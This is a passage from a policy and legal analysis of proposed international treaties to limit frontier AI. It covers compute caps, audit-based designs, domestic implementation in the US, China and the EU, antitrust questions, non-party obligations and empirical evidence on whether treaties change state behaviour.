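This design requires more of the institutes than they can yet deliver. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and no one can list every dangerous ability in advance. A clear failure to perform a dangerous task is reassuring, but a model that succeeds in a test may not be dangerous in practice. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

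The proposal is also ambiguous about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. According to one sentence, the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but according to the next, development stops if they determine that it does. An institute could easily be unable to reach either conclusion, and given the state of testing, that may be the usual result for the most advanced models. Training could then continue if the burden of proof is on the institute, but not if it is on the developer.

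National loyalties are another difficulty. Governments may let only their own institute examine sensitive models, so each institute would have to accept the others' results. China would have to trust an American institute's finding that an American model was safe, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they leave the power to enforce a pause with the states.

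### A method ten times as efficient

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and a laboratory then finds a method that produces equally able models with a tenth of the computation. A model that would have needed 10²⁴ FLOP now needs only 10²³, well below the cap. A gain of that size is plausible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, or tenfold in a little over two years. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, accounts for a sevenfold saving by itself.

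Under every design, a response depends on someone outside the laboratory hearing about the method. The MIRI draft addresses this best because it requires governments to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, though a researcher who used it might still be admitting to banned work.

Once the method is known, the MIRI draft has a strong first defence, because the method is not on the approved list and no one could lawfully use it in a run above 10²² operations. The director-general could also lower the cap to 10²³ the same day, but the cut would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both confirmed it. The country whose laboratory discovered the method might withhold confirmation in order to exploit it. Under the sister text, a majority of the council could confirm the cut over that country's objection, and the country would then have to obey or defy the treaty.

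Hidden chips are a harder problem. Before the discovery, training a model as capable as the cap allowed took two years on 16 unregistered H100s. It now takes 73 days. To restore the old margin, the treaty would have to lower the limit for unregistered clusters from 16 chips to fewer than two. In the MIRI timetable for registering clusters, the entry for a single chip is "Never". The Council can vote to lower the legal threshold, but at some point inspectors would no longer be able to enforce it.

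Under Miotti's 2023 draft, the parties would take up the matter at their next annual conference, which could be almost a year away. The draft acknowledges that thresholds will have to fall but includes no voting rule for lowering them. It gives that job to the planned agency, so the response could stall if the parties had not yet agreed to create it. A separate clause bans human-level AI regardless of how much computation it uses, but someone would have to decide whether the new model was human-level.

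The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would at first miss any model that the new method brought below its threshold. Lowering the threshold should be easier than under a ban, because setting it too low would subject developers to some unnecessary audits but wouldn't stop them from building anything. Once auditors had the model, they would test what it could do, so how efficiently it was trained would matter much less. But Scholefield and colleagues do not say how the institutes would vote, or what would happen if the American and Chinese institutes chose different thresholds.

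*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also assumes a compute cap, though it is mainly about how limits should end. It recommends a first period of five years and acknowledges that a cap won't stop AI from improving during that period. If training efficiency kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer under an unchanged cap of 10²⁴ operations could, after five years, train a model as capable as one that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. Finke's procedure is for raising the cap, so a treaty that adopted it would need a separate procedure for lowering the cap.

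### What a body can decide later

A treaty can come before the science on technical details that a technical body can revise later. Numerical limits are the easiest to delegate this way. A training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP may be wrong, but a company planning a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP knows that it may go ahead, and the technical body can correct the cap later. The same approach can work for the size at which clusters must be registered, the list of approved techniques and the methods of inspection.

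The parties have to settle what counts towards the cap before it takes effect. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should cover only a model's initial training, or also its later refinement and the computation used to run it. The MIRI draft counts any process that changes the model's internal settings, but not ordinary use. Scher and colleagues defended excluding use by saying that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. That judgement now looks weaker. By November 2026, jacquesthibs reports, the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". If permitted models can find better algorithms, a treaty that counts only training leaves open one of the main ways around it. Scher and colleagues foresaw that limits on use might become necessary, and warned that these would be more invasive.

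A research ban needs a definition of what it covers from the start. A government could enforce a cap from the first day, but it could hardly punish scientists for work that would "significantly increase" a model's abilities until the technical body had explained what that phrase means. The MIRI draft gives the body power to define the banned research and revise the definition. Until the body defines it, cautious researchers would abandon harmless projects and others would carry on with their work.

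The hardest decision to delegate is how much risk to accept. The US nuclear regulator aims to keep a reactor's chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year, but no government has adopted a comparable figure for AI catastrophe. An expert body might one day estimate the danger of a particular model, but someone would still have to decide whether the benefits were worth it. Governments can put off that decision under a cap, whereas a treaty based on audits would leave it to the institutes as soon as a model looked dangerous. The institutes would then be defining "unacceptable risk" themselves.

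### When to raise the limits

A cap only postpones the choice, because someone will eventually propose to raise it. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for, among other things, years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse, but they leave the exact conditions open. Miotti's draft allows the future agency to lift the cap once it has "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy systems above the cap, without defining what evidence would qualify.

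Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that named the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke graded possible conditions for ending an AI treaty by how accurately they would track the danger, how easily the parties could verify them, how much sovereignty they would preserve, and whether they had precedents.

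A fixed end date is easy to verify but has no connection to whether AI has become safer, and developers who expected the limits to expire would spend the last months preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents seems more relevant, but the weaker models in use might be harmless while stronger ones would not be. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an accident. Progress in safety research is the most accurate criterion but the hardest to specify. Finke describes one attempt to build a model that attackers could not trick into producing harmful output. No tester beat it on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of trying, but several people did within five days of its developers opening the challenge to the public. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have raised its cap too soon.

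Finke would have a new organisation propose the conditions during the five years of limits, and require the parties to agree to them. Finke's table lists this option as "N/A" for both accuracy and ease of verification, because the conditions don't exist yet. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or end them. A party could leave on four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke chose such a short period so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

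The outcome of a deadlock may matter more than the conditions. Finke's agreement ends unless the parties agree to continue it, so a government that wants to race can end it by withholding consent. The MIRI agreement has no end date, and either Washington or Beijing could keep the cap in place indefinitely by refusing to raise it. A government convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone should prefer the MIRI rule, while one with doubts would probably sign only an agreement that expires.

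## What would a treaty change in law?

Under the MIRI draft, governments would have to report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it began and admit inspectors. Treaties bind states, so these duties would fall on the countries that join, even when a private company does the training. A company in San Francisco would have no duty to report a run or admit inspectors until American law required it.

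### From a treaty clause to an American company

If a president sought the Senate's consent to a treaty, senators could attach conditions. They attached 28 when they approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The United States makes most of its international commitments outside this procedure (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). Ordinary majorities in both houses can approve a congressional-executive agreement, as they did in 1972 for the first US-Soviet limits on missile launchers. A president can also sign a sole executive agreement, which needs no vote but rests on the president's own powers.

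A sole executive agreement would be the quickest option and would probably affect companies least. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to consular help, and that American courts had to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who was on death row, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A treaty is enforceable in American courts only if its text shows that it should take effect by itself ("self-executing") or if Congress passes a law to carry it out. A president's order cannot make it enforceable. The United States still owed Mexico the reviews under international law, but Texas executed Medellín that August.

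A clause beginning "Each Party shall report" looks like an instruction to governments, and only Congress can create the penalties it would need. Congress has created penalties for a treaty before, though not often. Earlier arms-control treaties mostly limited deployed weapons and rarely covered factories, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1993 report to Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment. The chemical weapons treaty did cover factories, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the American law implementing it as a precedent for binding AI companies.

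That law, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, requires firms that handle the listed chemicals to keep records and file reports, which the government passes to the treaty organisation in The Hague. Before an inspection, officials must ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, officials can seek a warrant. A judge must issue one for a routine inspection if the government shows that the site falls under the rules, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. A firm that obstructs an inspection risks a fine of up to $25,000 a day. Firms can sue the US government if they lose trade secrets to an inspector.

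Congress could copy most of this for AI, but some parts would work badly. A fine of $25,000 a day is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The act normally keeps inspectors away from research data unless the convention requires access, but research data is most of what they would want to see at an AI laboratory. The probable-cause rule would matter most for a hidden data centre. If the evidence came from Chinese intelligence, Beijing might not want to show it to an American judge.

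The act also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security and bars samples from leaving the country for analysis, although the convention gives its parties no right to do either. A frontier AI law would probably include a similar security exception. Presidents would have far more reason to use it to block inspection of a leading AI laboratory than of a pesticide plant, and China would expect the same exception for its own laboratories.

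Carrying out a treaty domestically can also take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and inspectors did not reach US commercial plants until 2000. In three years an AI developer could train several generations of models. Negotiators could avoid this gap by making the treaty take effect only once each major party had its domestic law in place.

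Congress probably has the power to pass such a law even without a treaty, because it may regulate interstate commerce and AI is a heavily interstate business. A treaty would strengthen Congress's case. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain. Lower courts had struck down a similar law passed without a treaty. The Court was more cautious in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Prosecutors had used the chemical weapons act against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle, and the justices read the act narrowly so that it did not cover a local assault. Three of them wanted to limit the treaty power itself. A law limited to billion-dollar data centres would be much safer from legal challenge than one that also covered hobbyists.

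### What a president can undo

The United States had a reporting duty of this kind for about fifteen months without a treaty. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies tell the Commerce Department about planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His administration has since intervened more directly. In June 2026, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. A president can therefore do a good deal by order and by request, but the next president can end those measures alone, while repealing a statute requires Congress.

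The treaty would be less secure than the act. The Constitution does not set out how the United States leaves a treaty, and *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan 2018) describes a long-standing dispute between Congress and presidents over the question. Presidents have mostly won it. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power. In 2020 the first Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty, on surveillance flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required.

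An implementing act would remain law after the United States withdrew from the treaty, but some of its powers might lapse. Under the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a judge can issue a warrant for a routine inspection only while the convention "is in force for the United States". If Congress copied those words, a president could end compulsory routine inspections of AI laboratories by leaving the treaty. Congress could instead give domestic inspectors powers that did not depend on the treaty.

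Congress can also override a treaty while the United States remains a party to it. American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty when the two conflict, but ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* points out that this still puts the country in breach of international law, so judges try hard to read the two as compatible.

### China and the European Union

China's constitution does not specify how treaties rank in domestic law, and the government usually implements them through statutes and regulations. It can do so quickly, as it did when it issued its rules on controlled chemicals in 1995, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. A duty to report training runs would need new rules, because the 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public but not systems that a company has not released to the public.

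China could later use its own law to justify not carrying out the treaty. Its 2023 Foreign Relations Law provides that carrying out treaties must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests, which is an even broader excuse than the American security exception. American inspectors also could not rely on an independent Chinese court to get them into a laboratory that the Communist Party wanted closed, so their access would depend on the Party's continuing interest in the treaty.

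The European Union could join a treaty in its own name, as it did with the Council of Europe convention. Its member states would probably have to ratify too, because national security remains their responsibility. A treaty the EU concludes binds its institutions and member states and outranks ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act. But the EU would still need a regulation to give companies clear duties and inspectors a right of entry.

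### What the duty would meet there

Some US states have already passed laws regulating frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

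EU law comes closest to the treaty duty. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so the notice may come before training ends. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

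CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds four measures that recur in American state bills and international approaches, including a written safety framework. It also finds the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice passed. That helps explain why neither the state laws nor the AI Act requires developers to get permission before training a model.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than legislation does. MIRI's absolute cap of 10²⁴ is a hundredth of the level at which SB 53 begins, so the treaty would forbid any new model large enough to come under California's law without an exemption. The state laws would then matter mainly for models that companies had already trained. A treaty based on audits would fit the state laws better, since its institutes could use the incident reports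 and audits that states already require.

Treaties and the laws that implement them override conflicting state law, so Congress could replace the state rules or let them add to the federal ones. Companies that dislike having a different law in every state might support an implementing act. Legislators can also act before any treaty exists. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI.

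### Rivals who agree to slow down

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They say most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. That day, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied in agreement.

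The suit may well fail, because an essay and three public replies are thin evidence of an agreement. But AI companies that did agree to cap their training could lose in court even if the cap made everyone safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that public safety justified their ban on competitive bidding.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the administration was calling the request an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI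 Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

A treaty could help because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors, and obeying a statute is not an agreement. If Congress implemented a treaty by capping training, Anthropic and Google could both stop at the cap without coordinating. The subscribers would have little to object to, since they told the court that they do not oppose regulation, or even a request for an exemption. Their lawyer complained about "private self-serving agreements".

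Some safety work requires rivals to talk, for example to warn one another about an escaped model or to agree on how to count computation. Congress could protect this work by writing an antitrust defence into the implementing act. It did so for oil companies in 1975, after the United States joined an international programme for sharing oil in an emergency. Companies that help carry out the programme can plead the defence if they follow approved plans and antitrust authorities monitor them. An AI version could cover incident warnings and joint testing, while agreements on prices, customers or a private cap below the legal one would remain open to challenge.

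Even without a treaty, however, companies could get legal protection for cooperating on AI safety. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a federal bill to protect joint work on AI security. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state government could authorise joint safety measures. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought official guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

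An American exemption would let American companies slow down together while DeepSeek and Zhipu carried on. A treaty with China would have the advantage of putting the same cap on all of them.

### What a treaty can ask of outsiders

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has six articles that matter to a state that has not joined.

| Article | Rule | What it could mean for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
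| 18 | A state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify | A signatory should not rush to finish a training run that the treaty would forbid |
| 34 | A treaty creates no duties or rights for a non-party without its consent | The training cap does not bind an outsider |
| 35 | A non-party takes on a duty only if the parties intend it and the non-party accepts in writing | A chip-making country could accept inspections without joining |
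| 36 | A non-party gains a right if the parties intend it and the non-party assents, which the law presumes if it stays silent | Members could promise outsiders access to monitored computing power |
| 37 | Ending an accepted duty takes the consent of both sides, unless they agreed otherwise; members may withdraw a right unless they meant it to be permanent | The chip-making country could not drop its inspections alone |
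| 38 | A treaty rule can bind a non-party if it becomes customary international law | Outsiders might eventually owe the same basic duty as members |

Article 18's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before joining it is more useful for AI than for most subjects. A signatory can dismantle extra missiles later, but it cannot take back a dangerous model that it has trained and published, so other governments could fairly argue that the training run had defeated the treaty's purpose. However, a state can easily end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did for the International Criminal Court in 2002 with a short letter.

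Article 34 is a serious problem for the part of the MIRI draft that would let members use force against non-members. Members can promise not to object if one of them bombs a data centre in a country that never joined, but they cannot make the attack lawful against that country. The attacker would still need a justification under the UN Charter, such as self-defence or the Security Council's permission.

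The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Mulligan notes that American courts and the executive branch nonetheless treat much of it as customary law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a practice because they believe it is legally required. The convention is an example of a treaty influencing a country that has not ratified it.

### When a treaty rule becomes custom

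The leading test comes from a dispute over how to divide the North Sea seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use the equidistance rule, which draws a boundary where every point is equally far from the two neighbouring countries' coasts. This would have left West Germany with a small share because its coast curves inward. Germany had signed but not ratified a 1958 convention containing the rule. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had become customary law and therefore bound Germany anyway.

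In its *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment (1969), the International Court of Justice rejected, by eleven votes to six, the argument that a treaty's equidistance rule for seabed boundaries had become custom. It accepted that a treaty rule can become custom, but set demanding conditions. The rule must be "of a fundamentally norm-creating character", able to serve as a general rule of law. State practice must be "extensive and virtually uniform", including among states whose interests the rule specially affects. States must also follow the practice because they believe the law requires it. The equidistance rule was weak on the first condition because the convention let states agree on another line, made an exception for special circumstances and allowed reservations. The Court added that a rule can become custom within a short time, which would matter for AI.

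Most of the MIRI draft would not qualify as customary international law. Its numerical cap has exemptions, and a technical body can revise it, so it is no more a general rule of law than equidistance was. Custom also could not provide American and Chinese inspectors. A broader prohibition might qualify, such as a duty not to allow the development of superintelligence that nobody knows how to control.

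If the United States and China both joined and complied with that prohibition, it would have a reasonable chance of becoming customary international law. It affects them most because nearly all the leading developers are theirs. If both stayed out and kept building, even 150 ratifications would not be enough. Most of those 150 countries have never had the chips to train a frontier model, so the fact that they haven't trained one doesn't show that they think the law forbids it. If only one of the two joined and the other kept building, practice would still not be uniform among the states most affected.

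Supporters of a treaty without the major powers could reply that every country is specially affected because a catastrophe would affect them all. This argument has moral force, but it makes the word "specially" meaningless, and the United States and China would be unlikely to accept it.

A treaty's success can also make customary law harder to prove. Richard Baxter, an American lawyer who later sat on the International Court, pointed out in 1970 that when members obey a treaty, their conduct may show only that they are keeping their promise. Evidence of a separate customary duty has to come largely from non-members, and fewer of them remain as more states join, a problem known as Baxter's paradox. If every country except the United States joined an AI treaty, the only independent practice would be American, and it would probably contradict the rule. Judges have sometimes inferred a legal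 belief from votes and declarations, so members of an AI treaty could help by stating that they consider the basic prohibition binding on everyone.

A state outside the treaty is not bound by even an established rule of customary law if it objected clearly while the rule was forming and kept objecting. The International Court of Justice applied this persistent objector rule in 1951, when it found that a British-backed limit on the width of bays a state could close off did not bind Norway, which had always opposed it. President Trump's rejection of any international scheme to govern AI might count as the start of such an objection, though the objection would apply more clearly to an inspectorate than to the principle of human control.

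Even if the United States failed to object in time, customary international law would have little domestic effect. Its place in American law is disputed, and it would not require OpenAI to file a report.

### Forty years outside the law of the sea

For more than forty years, the United States has followed many of the rules in the main treaty on the oceans without joining it. Ronald Reagan refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, mainly because it put mining of the deep seabed under an international authority. In March 1983 he announced that the United States would nevertheless follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation and overflight, and would respect other countries' rights off their coasts if they respected American ones. He also claimed an exclusive economic zone extending 200 nautical miles from the American coast, as the convention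 allows.

Much of this was self-interest. The US Navy wanted free passage everywhere and would have demanded it without a convention, so the treaty does not explain all of America's good conduct. But the United States did change its position on some points. It had defended a territorial sea of three nautical miles for generations, and in 1988 it adopted the convention's limit of twelve, partly because the convention's right of passage through straits protected the free passage it cared about most.

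The United States accepts parts of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it has never accepted the International Seabed Authority. A 1994 agreement rewrote the mining rules to meet American objections, and President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate, which has never voted on it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under a 1980 American law, including for areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. Days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for permission to mine the Pacific seabed. The head of the Authority and the Chinese government both objected. About 170 parties have accepted the convention's rule that those minerals are reserved for humanity as a whole, but the United States can answer that it never accepted that rule.

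An AI treaty without the United States might follow the same pattern. The United States could accept a general rule against uncontrollable AI, and even press other countries to respect it, while refusing to report training runs to an international body. That would help somewhat if the rule made reckless projects harder to defend. But the United States used shipping lanes every day, so it had a constant reason to want shipping rules that everyone followed. A government that believed it was about to win a race to superintelligence would have a strong reason to break the AI rule.

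### One resolution for every state

The UN Security Council can bind states that have not joined a treaty, without waiting for its rules to become customary international law. In April 2004 it unanimously passed Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to have laws that stop non-state actors from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution bound India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council set up a committee to collect national reports but let each government decide how to write and enforce its laws, and the results have been uneven.

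A UN Security Council resolution on AI, modelled on Resolution 1540, could require every state to license large training runs, track AI chips and punish unlicensed projects. This would work well against a company looking for a country with no rules. It would do less about the leading laboratories, because Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity acting without a state's lawful authority. Under the same definition, a company with an American or Chinese licence would fall outside the new resolution, however dangerous its work. The United States would also need domestic law to impose new duties on its companies, as it would under a treaty.

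The Council could adopt a broader text, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoed it. The five accepted Resolution 1540 easily because it was aimed at terrorists and smugglers and did not restrict their own arsenals. If the United States and China agreed on a cap, they could use the Council to extend it within weeks to countries that had not signed the agreement, provided that Russia, Britain and France did not veto the move. The Council could not impose a cap on the United States or China against its will, because either could veto it.

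## Do treaties change what governments do?

Governments keep most of the treaties they join. The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in 1979 that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", and many researchers have since reached a similar conclusion. High compliance is weak evidence that an AI treaty would change what governments do, however, because governments choose which treaties to join and seldom join one they expect to break.

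Suppose 100 states can join a treaty and 60 do. Of those 60, 57 follow its main rule, but 54 would have followed it without the treaty. Ten of the 40 states that stayed out also follow the rule.

| | States | Follow the rule | Would follow it if there were no treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 60 | 57 (95%) | 54 (90%) |
| Non-members | 40 | 10 (25%) | 10 (25%), assuming the treaty did not affect them |

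Members are 70 percentage points more likely than non-members to follow the rule, but the treaty raised compliance among its members by only 5 points. The other 65 points are the selection effect, meaning that the governments that joined would have been that much more likely to comply even without the treaty. Researchers can count everything in the table except the last column, which shows what would have happened without the treaty, and the estimate of the treaty's effect depends on that column.

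A difference of five points can still be valuable, depending on which countries account for it. Only six members would have broken the rule without the treaty, and it changed the behaviour of three of them. An AI treaty with this record would have achieved most of what its supporters want if two of those three were the United States and China, but almost nothing if none of the three had a large data centre.

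### A dispute about currency rules

Von Stein (2005) points out in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that comparing a treaty's members with non-members is like testing a drug by letting people decide whether to take it, because states choose which treaties to join. If mainly sick people take the drug, the difference in health between them and everyone else reveals little about whether it works. Medical researchers solve this problem by assigning patients at random, but nobody can assign treaties to states.

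Researchers usually begin by adjusting for things they can measure, such as wealth or democracy. Some also pair each state that joined a treaty with a similar one that didn't, a method called matching. Neither method accounts for unmeasured causes, such as a finance minister's private belief in open markets. Researchers can try to account for these with a selection model, which estimates how likely each state was to join, then tests whether states that joined for reasons the data don't explain also behave unusually well. This requires strong assumptions about how those hidden reasons vary among states.

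Political scientists have used all these methods in a long debate about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A state that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for imports and similar current transactions. In 2000, Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between states that had accepted the article and those that had not, and found that accepting it made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

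Von Stein reanalysed the same data, which covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. States that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for the others. But much of the change came before acceptance. Among states that later accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent about four years before they did so. The IMF usually urged a country to accept the article only after it had removed most of its restrictions, so acceptance partly reflected changes the country had already made.

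Von Stein used a selection model to estimate that acceptance made a state 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. By these estimates, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect found with the usual method. Von Stein concluded that the article mostly screened states, by admitting those already likely to comply, and did little to constrain them afterwards.

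In the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can do both. A government that intends to comply may still be tempted to cheat in a crisis, and it has more to lose by cheating if it has joined the treaty. They also argued that countries may improve their conduct because they plan to join, in which case the treaty caused some of the early improvement.

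Simmons and Hopkins's statistical criticism was more damaging. Von Stein's model included a variable marking the years after a state had joined, which predicts membership perfectly and makes the estimates unreliable. They then reran the model without its correction for hidden selection. For a state one year after its last restriction, the estimated effect was 16 points without the correction and 13 with it, so most of the fall from 27 to 13 came from other choices, such as how to adjust for the passage of time.

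Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching. They took 66 countries that had newly accepted the article and looked for countries that were similar on measures including past restrictions, openness to foreign capital and democracy. They found close matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after acceptance, members were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 43 points. Von Stein's estimate of 13 points falls inside that range. The article probably did constrain governments for at least a short time, but the size of the effect remained uncertain even with thirty years of data on more than a hundred countries.

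### What 224 studies add up to

A 2022 study led by Steven Hoffman combined evidence on the effects of treaties. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 quantitative studies. The team could combine the results of only 82, covering 53 treaties.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no detectable effect on average, though one statistical study of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty found an effect. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. Membership of the main postwar trade agreement was associated with less child labour, although the agreement was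 about tariffs.

Failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none, and the method may overstate how well trade treaties work compared with others. The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from random variation. This lets researchers compare results on child labour with results on trade volumes, but a Z-statistic rises with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect. Economists have trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while people who study torture or arms control have much less data.

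Trade might be different because, as *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains, trade agreements are an exchange of concessions, so each member has an interest in the others' compliance and can bring a claim if they cheat. A government has no comparable stake in how another treats its prisoners. An AI cap would resemble trade in this respect, because the United States would accept limits on its companies largely to limit China's, and vice versa. But trade agreements also create exporters who profit from keeping them, whereas a cap on training would mostly burden the companies it covers.

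Poirier and Hoffman's advice most relevant to AI is that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort outside trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature that seemed to make treaties outside those two areas more effective. Oversight, complaint procedures and transparency made no measurable difference. The advice is too confident because the finding rests on two treaties with enforcement clauses, both about the environment. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that two of the five environmental treaties had such clauses and none of the other 28 treaties outside trade and finance did. Poirier also told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that trade treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism.

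Effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Poirier suggests that negotiations, with their publicity and contact between officials, may matter more than the law that follows. If so, talks between Washington and Beijing could affect AI development before either government ratifies anything. But the currency dispute suggests that governments sign when they are already changing course, and the averages are consistent with both explanations.

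### Rights on paper

Human rights treaties are a hard test because a government that breaks one usually harms only its own people. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't. After adjusting for wealth, war, democracy and other influences, Hathaway found that ratification was not reliably associated with better practices for any treaty, and seemed to be associated with worse practices for several. Among full democracies, however, ratification was associated with better practices.

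Hathaway argues that ratifying a treaty lets a government express a position. If nobody checks what it does next, it can win praise for ratifying and face less pressure to change. For example, Hathaway found that members of the UN torture convention, which include China, had torture records almost indistinguishable on average from those of non-members.

Hathaway acknowledged that the negative results could have less alarming explanations. Governments with bad records may be more eager to ratify, or monitors may learn more about abuses in countries that have joined. Christopher Fariss later found evidence that human rights monitors had become stricter over the decades, so the same conduct earned a worse score in later years. After correcting for this, he found that governments that had ratified the torture convention tended to treat people better.

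*Guest Post by Yon Lupu* addresses whether countries would have followed the rules anyway. Lupu's 2013 study estimated governments' unobserved preferences from the other treaties they had joined, then compared states with similar preferences. Lupu found a clear benefit from the convention on discrimination against women, but not from the torture convention or the main treaty on civil and political rights. This is a clever way to measure willingness, but it misses governments that feel differently about one subject than about treaties in general. For example, an American president might like trade agreements and still refuse a limit on AI.

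Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the most hopeful account, finds that several treaties improved governments' conduct, mostly in countries that were partly democratic or becoming so. People there had abuses to complain about and some chance of winning. The treaties added less in stable democracies, and in dictatorships it was too dangerous to use them. An overall average hides this pattern because it mixes countries where a treaty could help with many where it couldn't.

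### Help the violator or punish it?

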